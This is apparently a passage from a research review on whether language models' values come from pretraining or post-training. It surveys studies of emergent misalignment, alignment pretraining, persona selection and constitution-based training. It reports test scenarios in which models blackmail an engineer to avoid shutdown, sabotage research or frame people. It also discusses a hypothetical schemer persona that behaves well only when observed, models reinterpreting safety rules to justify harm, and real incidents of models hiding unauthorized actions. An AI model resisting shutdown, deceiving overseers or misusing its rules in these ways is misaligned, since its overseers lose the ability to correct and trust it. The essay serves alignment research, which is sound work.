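LIMA and the stage-by-stage studies can't separate these possibilities, because they all start from finished base models and look at their outputs afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues say that they leave pretraining aside. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a task that required an earlier version of Olmo to keep track of information in its prompt. The model failed to recall the information 194 times out of 400 before fine-tuning and 58 times afterwards. But even before fine-tuning, a simple program that read the model's internal activity could already recover the right information with 79 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning produced the largest change in the output, but that doesn't establish that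 it formed the underlying representation.

The studies of emergent misalignment come closer to an answer. OpenAI's researchers looked for existing representations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on the base GPT-4o model's activity while it processed pretraining text. The feature that most strongly pushed the original assistant toward misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. This looks very much like selection, although a tool built from the base model's features may describe any change in terms of those features and miss something new.

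The misaligned models also kept representations of good behaviour. In the Llama experiment, the researchers took the internal direction associated with honesty from the original model and strengthened it in the misaligned one. The misaligned model's score on an honesty test rose from 46 to as much as 79 percent, above the original model's 56. Its rate of misaligned answers fell too, but only from 40.7 to between 21 and 24 percent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features were less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of these could realign the models.

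Training on unrelated datasets does seem to give models similar values. The Olmo researchers also trained Llama models on three narrow datasets about finance, medicine and sports, all known to cause emergent misalignment, and the three models ended up with similar value rankings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If so, the model's state before that training partly determines which answers become misaligned.

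I think the strongest evidence is that fine-tuned models express ideas missing from the small dataset. Thousands of snippets of insecure code contain no opinions about humanity, so a model that starts recommending human enslavement after training on them must have learned that idea somewhere else. For a model without safety training, pretraining is the obvious candidate. This doesn't show that every small dataset works by selecting from what the model already learned. Liu and colleagues' models changed most on the questions their training had covered, as we would expect if fine-tuning had also built some new, narrower habits. A decisive test would hold the small dataset fixed and vary the pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did.

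If small datasets mostly select among characters the model learned in pretraining, adding the right dataset can still be enough to change a model's values, but that is no reason to think the dataset accounts for most of the influence on them. A developer who selects a character with a few hundred conversations also gets the traits that pretraining attached to it, including many that the conversations never mention. Training on insecure code produced a villain, and training on conversations in which an assistant admits its mistakes might produce a broadly conscientious character, or one that also apologizes when it has done nothing wrong.

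## The case that the bulk of the data sets a model's values

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and varied only what the earlier training text contained about AI. They suspected that text about AI might be self-fulfilling. A model that has read mostly about AIs that deceive people and seize power may, when told it is an AI, predict that it will do the same.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

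The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety, and it wrote 4,174 test questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option is always tempting because it would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals.

For the 2,671 questions based on posts and podcasts, other models then wrote about 15 million documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. Each question got roughly 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The 1,503 questions based on the textbook got no documents, so they show whether any effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

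Four base models then answered the questions. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and this was replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of either misaligned or aligned documents, 1 percent of the total.

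| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that chose at random or always picked the first option would score 50 percent. The ordinary model scored 45 percent, which is close to no preference. The rise to 51 percent is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model bad, and there was no rise on the textbook questions. Indifference can't explain the falls to 31 and 9 percent, because an indifferent model would score about 50.

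The drop on the textbook questions shows only limited generalization, because those questions have the same format and author and cover the same worries about deception and power. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues concede that the similarity between the documents and the tests may be the main reason for the effect. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. They suggest that this is because stories are mostly plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't apply a lesson from low-stakes fiction to a high-stakes decision.

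All four models then went through identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the aligned documents. The model trained on the misaligned documents also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. One explanation is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

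The gap between 34 and 9 percent probably makes post-training look weaker than it is. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as users asking for dangerous information, while the added documents were about AIs that deceive their developers or resist control. Post-training on that subject might have closed much of the gap.

The timing results also complicate the case for pretraining. Some models saw no aligned documents until midtraining, the last tenth of base training. Others saw them only in a further billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were aligned documents. Before post-training, these late additions changed the models' choices slightly more than aligned documents spread throughout training did. After post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout made 13.2 percent misaligned choices, and the one with them only at the very end made 15.2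 percent. (Both figures are higher than the 9 percent above, apparently because these models weren't instructed to be honest and harmless.) Developers can therefore try new documents without repeating a whole training run. But a model could also train almost entirely on ordinary text and still get most of the benefit from 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

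Tice and colleagues' models were too small to work as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the documents' effect.

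On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three made far fewer misaligned choices. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests. Three of these checked whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, whether it deceived users in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and whether it would blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. The models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained on neither set. Perhaps training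 on documents about alignment helped regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

In the agent tests, models could break rules secretly or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three models' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly.

The two studies agree where they overlap, on questions with two written options. Several differences in design could explain why the effect was weaker in the larger model:

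- *Dilution.* The number of added tokens was similar to Tice and colleagues' late additions, but the base model had probably read far more beforehand. OpenAI doesn't give the figure. If it was 5 trillion tokens, the documents made up 0.007 percent of the total, compared with about 0.1 percent in the smaller study.
- *Reinforcement learning.* Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although none of it targeted safety, and on the more realistic tests this mattered more than the choice of documents.
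- *Reasoning.* OpenAI's models reasoned before they answered, which may have made them less dependent on whatever the documents had made most familiar.
- *Room for improvement.* A model that already chooses well on most questions can't gain much from more examples of good choices.

No experiment has varied these one at a time. The simplest reading is that the documents mostly taught the models what an AI does in one type of dilemma. This resembles the shallow generalization that paraphrased test questions produce. Introducing the documents earlier or using more of them might still create a broader disposition, and OpenAI suggests trying both.

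### Values that come with the base model

Another approach is to compare whole base models. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, developers often train a reward model to score answers as people would. They build it from an existing language model, so it could carry values from pretraining into the stage meant to correct them.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".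 Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to "Freedom" and "Love" respectively. The difference is one of emphasis, since even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words in their top ten.

The mathematics of preference training gives one reason to expect such differences to last. Suppose a developer trains a base model to earn a high reward $r$, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

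$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z_x$:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}.$$

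The reward multiplies the base model's odds but doesn't replace them. If a base model is eight times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the reward favours "Love" by a factor of four, the trained model will still answer "Freedom" twice as often as "Love".

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the reward that would turn any one model into another. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Christian and colleagues calculated it for Gemma and Llama, giving little weight to words that neither model would use. In the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

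The researchers then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Llama and Gemma became roughly similar after about 100,000 preference pairs, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

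These results show that a model already has leanings when preference training begins. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the data, because Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training method. The controlled experiments started from versions that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so some of the difference may come from that post-training, although the pretrained versions differed in the same way. One-word answers are also very different from the decisions an assistant makes.

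### Choosing among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. These include real people, fictional villains and AIs. Post-training then refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. Each training example makes the model more like the sort of character who would give the answer in that example.

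A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. If $c$ is a character and the examples are prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, then

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

Pretraining sets $P(c)$, the weight each character has at the start, and post-training then adjusts these weights. Suppose pretraining gives equal weight to an honest adviser and a flatterer, and a ninth as much to a schemer, who acts exactly like the adviser except when nobody is checking. Post-training uses conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake, and the adviser is twice as likely as the flatterer to make each correction. After ten conversations, the odds favor the adviser over the flatterer by 1,024 to 1. The odds still favor the adviser over the schemer by only 9 to 1, and they would be the same after a million conversations, because the two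 give the same answers whenever someone is checking.

If this is roughly right, it is the strongest reason for alignment researchers to care about pretraining. Post-training can only separate characters that would respond differently to its examples. When characters would respond the same way, the starting weights determine which one the model adopts. Pretraining text about how AIs behave when unobserved could change those weights.

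A good deal of evidence supports the looser version of the account. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it. In an older experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training included no examples of it doing so.

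*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and that researchers can still use them to steer the model after post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about people can give the assistant traits of the characters it resembles.

Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model complete the user's words. The model gave 88 percent probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. Across 50 versions, its base model typically gave the two sides nearly equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts outside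 the Assistant's own lines, which merely selecting a character wouldn't do.

They are also unsure whether the account will hold as post-training grows, since reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on, as it has in chess and Go programs. The account seemed to them no less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. The account is also rather easy to apply after the fact, because almost any behaviour would suit some character. Its value depends on predictions that researchers make in advance, such as the prediction that adding a new character to pretraining should change the assistant.

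### Writing the assistant into pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had a model comment on about 51 million web documents from the assistant's point of view. These were all the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, plus a random sample of harmless ones totalling the same number of tokens. Each comment is a first-person moral reflection, averaging 53 tokens. They inserted it at a random point in the document, preceded by a special marker that post-training later uses for the assistant's replies.

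The documents with reflections made up about 10 percent of the total, but the reflections made up only about 0.55 percent of the tokens. The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in the final stage, and some not at all. All then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, whose answers followed the constitution too.

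On questions with four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution, the model trained on reflections from the start chose correctly 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for the ordinary model. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, early reflections lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 18 percentage points, while reflections added only at the end gave no such benefit. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers), late reflections worked at least as well as early ones, and every version with reflections gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary model.

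Most of the improvement appeared only after post-training. Before post-training, the models with and without early reflections differed by less than 3 points on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found a large difference before post-training, which post-training reduced. A likely reason is that their documents described AI assistants directly, whereas the reflections belonged to a character, and nothing led the model to respond as that character until post-training linked the character to the assistant.

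It isn't clear what makes that link. An earlier post by Minder, Jiao and colleagues on a model with 1.7 billion parameters attributed it to the marker. When post-training used the same marker as pretraining, the reflections cut successful jailbreaks by 60 to 63 percent. When it used a different one, the benefit disappeared, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than against the ordinary model. In the later paper, changing the marker made little difference, and the most important factor was how closely the post-training conversations resembled the reflections in content and style. Jailbreaks succeeded against one version 39 percent of the time after post-training on ordinary conversations, compared with 12 percent after matching ones. Both studies found that the benefits of good pretraining can be lost, but they suggest different ways to prevent this.

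The clearest evidence that values carried over from pretraining comes from a smaller experiment. Minder and colleagues removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution from the post-training data. The model that had seen reflections from the start cited those articles 21 percent as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. Citing a rule is easier than following it, but the model can only have learned these articles in pretraining.

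Minder and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. The matching conversations improved every model on all three kinds of test, including the models that had never seen a reflection. The early reflections also didn't help on dilemmas about accepting correction from people, where the ordinary model made the fewest misaligned choices. That is an awkward exception for a safety method. The smaller model gained only about 2 points on the dilemmas. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but they tested only two scales, with one training run for each version.

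The disagreement with Tice and colleagues about timing may come from differences between the tests. Adding text late in training worked well when the test resembled that text, as in Tice and colleagues' dilemmas. It failed on the unfamiliar dilemmas here and on OpenAI's chat and agent tests. Early training may be necessary for values to carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the only evidence for this so far comes from the 3-billion-parameter models.

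### How much of the data counts as the bulk?

The table brings the main results together. Shares are of the tokens in base training.

| Study and change | Tokens added | Share | Effect before post-training | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, aligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | Yes, 9% against 34% |
| The same, only at the very end | 500 million | 0.1% | Slightly larger | Mostly, 15.2% against 13.2% for documents throughout |
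| The same, misaligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | Rose from 45% to 51% | No, ended below the ordinary model |
| OpenAI, aligned or misaligned documents late | 340 million | Not published | Not the focus of the study | Only on questions close to the documents |
| Minder and colleagues, reflections throughout | 2.7 billion | 0.55% | About 3 points fewer misaligned choices | Grew to 18 points with matching post-training |
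| Christian and colleagues, different base models | None | Whole model differs | Different favourite words | Partly, depending on the model and the amount of preference data |

Hardly any of these experiments changed the bulk of the data. The additions that worked made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the tokens, and even the filter left more than 90 percent of the text in place. In Tice and colleagues' study, the added documents amounted to 5.5 billion tokens and the later fine-tuning to about 4 billion. Their result therefore compares two small datasets, and the one more relevant to the test had the greater effect. It shows that values can come from text a model is trained on before post-training, but doesn't show that they come from the bulk of that text.

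Those 5.5 billion tokens are also small only in relative terms. They are about 27 times the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates a person takes in while growing up.

Part of the objection can be answered. A 53-token reflection on human dignity can teach a model something only if the model already has some idea of what dignity is, which it gets from the rest of its training. These studies mostly establish one of the three meanings of "come from", that the added text is enough to change behaviour. They don't measure how much the rest of the data influences behaviour. Measuring that would require keeping the text about AI and the post-training fixed while replacing the general text, for instance by training one model mostly on novels and letters and another mostly on forums and advertising. No published study appears to have done this. The comparison of Llama with Gemma comes closest, but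 the two models differ in too many other ways.

It is also hard to say which pretraining data is relevant. A keyword filter can find text about AI, which might be nearly enough if the assistant were modelled only on other AIs. But if assistants also take on traits from the people in stories, as *Story Imprinting* reports, then biographies, advice columns and most fiction are relevant too, and the filter would miss almost all of them.

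## Whether models learn principles or memorize cases

Developers need to know how far a model's values extend beyond the examples it was trained on. Suppose a company trains an assistant on conversations in which a shop owner wants to tell customers that an item is in stock when it isn't, and the assistant declines to write the message. The assistant may have memorized this case or learned a principle against deceiving people. A memorized case would affect its behavior only in similar situations, while a principle would also apply where the only similarity is that someone would be misled.

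| New situation | Looks like the training? | Would someone be misled? | Memorized case predicts | Principle predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shop owner wants to hide a delay from customers | Yes | Yes | Declines | Declines |
| The assistant runs a warehouse, loses an order and has to report to its manager | No | Yes | Nothing in particular | Admits the loss |
| A novelist wants dialogue for a shopkeeper who lies about stock | Yes | No | Declines | Helps |

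Only the last two situations show whether a model has learned a principle or memorized a case. The difference is a matter of degree, since a model may apply a principle in a warehouse but not in a negotiation between governments.

A model that can state a principle may not follow it, and its behaviour is what counts. When asked for its rules, a model may say that an assistant must never deceive anyone, because the question resembles documents it has read about honest assistants. The same model might then blame a supplier for an order it lost itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a real example. A model working in a company's email system learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It wrote that using this information "could be considered blackmail", then decided to use it because the stakes were high.

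### Refusals, reasons and advice

That example comes from a set of fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025. In each, an AI agent can protect itself or advance its goal by doing something plainly unethical. Kutasov and colleagues used three of these scenarios, in which the agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time on average. Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the scenarios, so it couldn't have read about them. The researchers then trained it further on different datasets.

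| Further training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals in similar situations, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

For the plain refusals, Claude wrote thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little, since even memorized cases should help in situations close to the training data. One likely reason is that the model already behaved well in most such situations, so the transcripts mainly showed it what it would have done anyway. Many responses also ignored the unethical option, so those transcripts didn't show whether the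 assistant had rejected sabotage or never noticed the opportunity.

To get better responses, the researchers generated them with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, which they deleted before training. The assistant still refused in every transcript, but it now spent more time reasoning about its obligations. In one published response, an AI considers falsifying performance data, works through why that would be wrong, and decides to object openly to the unfair metric. A response generated without the instruction also turns down sabotage, but mentions its integrity in only one sentence. The improvement from 15 to 3 percent therefore suggests that the amount of ethical reasoning matters.

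In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences affect more than 10 percent of the network without human approval, because attacks have become faster. Claude suggests ways to speed up the approval process and leaves the choice of limit to the people responsible for the grid. Nobody is threatening to shut Claude down, and it has no tools it could misuse.

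With 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it did with 85 million tokens of near-test data, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

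The advice result nearly meets the standard set out above, because the advice and the tests have little in common except the reasons. But the researchers created that overlap deliberately. They began with a description of the failure, an AI willing to take extreme action for its own benefit, and had Claude list relevant principles before writing any dilemmas. The power grid conversation is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, which is fairly close to the issue of an AI resisting shutdown. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a chosen principle in a new kind of situation, but weaker evidence that it would do so with principles nobody had selected.

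It's also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the reasons given in the advice. As a last step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the trained model still made unethical choices 19 percent of the time, so training on conversations about dilemmas did very little unless the answers were good. But rewriting an answer can change its recommendation and tone as well as its explanation. A cleaner comparison would keep every recommendation and delete only the explanations.

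### Where safety training has gaps

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude blackmailed people in these tests. Its safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests put the model in charge of an email account.

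They suggest that in such a gap a model falls back on its pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories often go, with an AI that turns on people. If so, behaviour outside the training cases would tend to go wrong in a particular direction, as in the self-fulfilling effect that Tice and colleagues suspected.

In a test where Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the model sabotaged it much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The AI's name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so at least part of the model's good behaviour was tied to a particular character rather than to a principle.

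The researchers also tried to change what the model would fall back on. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had skipped the stories, even though the stories weren't written with blackmail or the other tests in mind. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The 65 percent starting rate was much higher than Sonnet 4's 22 percent, probably in part because these models had only light fine-tuning.

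Some of the stories portray what the researchers call good mental health, with characters who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

These results are consistent with a fallback but don't establish one. The stories could have taught the model something new about how to act, without any earlier habit taking over in the gaps. It is also unclear how widely the method works, since similar documents made little difference in OpenAI's more realistic tests.

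A small change to reinforcement learning gives further evidence that safety training can tie a model's behavior to surface features. Researchers took tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added descriptions of tools that were never useful, along with longer and more varied instructions. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. If it had learned why it should refuse, a list of irrelevant tools shouldn't have mattered. A plausible explanation is that it had partly learned to be careful only in plain chats, and the added variety made its caution less dependent on that format.

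### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

Training on documents about a constitution carries an obvious risk, which is that the model may memorize the text without internalizing it.

Kutasov and colleagues think this is only part of what happened. They trained models on different mixtures of constitutional documents, then gave each a small amount of general chat training. The models that remembered more facts about the constitution tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content.

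The correlation is encouraging but has another possible explanation. The models had trained on different numbers of document tokens, and they could have separately learned facts and good conduct from those documents. In that case, more training would improve both even if knowing the constitution had no effect on behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also report, as an unexplained finding, that reinforcement learning improved recall of the facts without improving open-ended alignment scores.

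The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", whereas a model that had fully taken on the character would give the same answer to both. Adding high-quality conversations to the training did not close this gap, which appeared even in Opus 4.5. A person who has learned an employer's official position may show a similar gap, and their answer to "what do you think" is usually the better guide to their behaviour.

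The format of training text affects what a model learns. When the researchers turned the documents into conversations with the same content, the models remembered fewer facts and made up more. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, and that conversations mostly teach it how to use them. A model trained on a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may learn that the assistant tends to invent things when asked about that subject. The two formats differed less on open questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

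### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) more directly isolates the effect of teaching a model the reasons for its intended behaviour. A model spec is a document, like Anthropic's constitution, that describes how a model should behave. During midtraining, the researchers train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour.

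In Li and colleagues' clearest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or only because of their taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a preference for American culture. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations.

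The copies learned different values. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in areas the cheese conversations hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on cheese preferences showed their value less strongly, so the cheese examples also contributed, apparently as evidence that this assistant holds the value the documents describe.

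This is strong evidence that examples alone don't determine which principle a model learns. The same examples supported two principles, and the model's earlier training determined which one it learned. This also makes a fine-tuning dataset harder to judge by inspection, because two developers could approve the same conversations and get models that agree about cheese but disagree about other things.

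Li and colleagues then tried the method on the scenarios in which an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it. They wrote a spec, based partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, that explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify every means. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, whereas the tests involved tools and long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the training documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, left it at 48 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the combination reduced the rate from 54 to 7 percent, and fine-tuning alone reduced it to 14 percent.

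Much more fine-tuning narrowed the difference. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. But Qwen3 also came close to zero misbehaviour without the documents when it had enough examples with written reasoning. Perhaps that many examples taught the principle by themselves, or perhaps they covered the test situations well enough that the model didn't need it. A test on which the model scores close to zero with or without the documents can't distinguish these possibilities.

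The researchers also compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and a third added more detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both additions made the models behave better in the tests. Their effects differed most clearly in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

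| What the spec contained | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is a more sophisticated version of reciting a rule and breaking it. The model has learned the rule well enough to argue from it, and a rule is easier to misuse when its purpose isn't stated. Adding subrules also helped, so covering more cases works too, though less efficiently than explaining the rules.

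### When models reproduce their training examples

Developers might also worry about values because models can reproduce many of the examples used to align them. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. Post-training adds special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a conversation and let it write the rest, including the user's question. They looked for the closest match to each result among about 939,000 fine-tuning examples.

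With ordinary string matching, almost nothing counted as memorized. This method scores two texts $A$ and $B$ as

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } A \text{ into } B}{\max(\text{length of } A,\ \text{length of } B)},$$

and the usual threshold is 0.9. One output asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and gave five options. The training data contained the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, but with different wrong options, so the pair scored only 0.70.

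Barbero and colleagues therefore also compared texts by meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The two arithmetic questions scored 0.986 on this measure, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the examples that can be extracted.

For the arithmetic question, the model had almost certainly memorized something. Both versions of the solution print exponents as ordinary digits, so that 6⁴ appears as 64, and a model that was merely good at arithmetic would be unlikely to make the same error. The overall estimate is less certain, because the researchers chose the threshold by looking at samples and nearly everything scores high on this scale. Even without the marker for the user's turn, the average best match was 0.857, compared with 0.892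 with it. Comparing the outputs with similar examples that the model had never seen, as Cooper and colleagues recommend for extraction, would show how many matches arise only because school mathematics questions are alike.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, also reproduced some of those problems word for word. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to repeat the questions. The probability of some questions rose a millionfold, from $10^{-11}$ in the base model to $10^{-5}$ after training. The base model may already have seen some of them in pretraining, in which case reinforcement learning partly made text it had already memorized easier to extract.

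This doesn't show that the models' values are shallow. Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any data that steers a model toward a desired ability, including mathematics and long-document reasoning, and the examples discussed here are mathematics problems. Even if a model could reproduce every conversation about honesty in its training data, that would show only that it had memorized them, not whether it had also learned to be honest.

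A model can also both memorize its training data and generalize from it, as may have happened with the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues used. At the earlier figures of 2.4 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with only 2 million parameters could store all 3 million tokens of that data. Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably have stored them many times over, yet the training still carried over to different kinds of situations. It could also have stored the 30 million tokens of plain refusals, which helped much less, so the capacity to memorize a dataset doesn't explain why the advice generalized better.

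Extraction could still help researchers find shallow values if they combined it with behavioural tests. They could identify the safety examples that a model reproduces most easily, then write new situations where the same reasons apply but everything else differs. A model that behaved well in situations close to the reproduced examples but badly in the new ones would have learned cases rather than principles.

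### Why the successes may not be typical

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a much less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team studies what happens inside models and has recently investigated real incidents. Lindsey mentions models that aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

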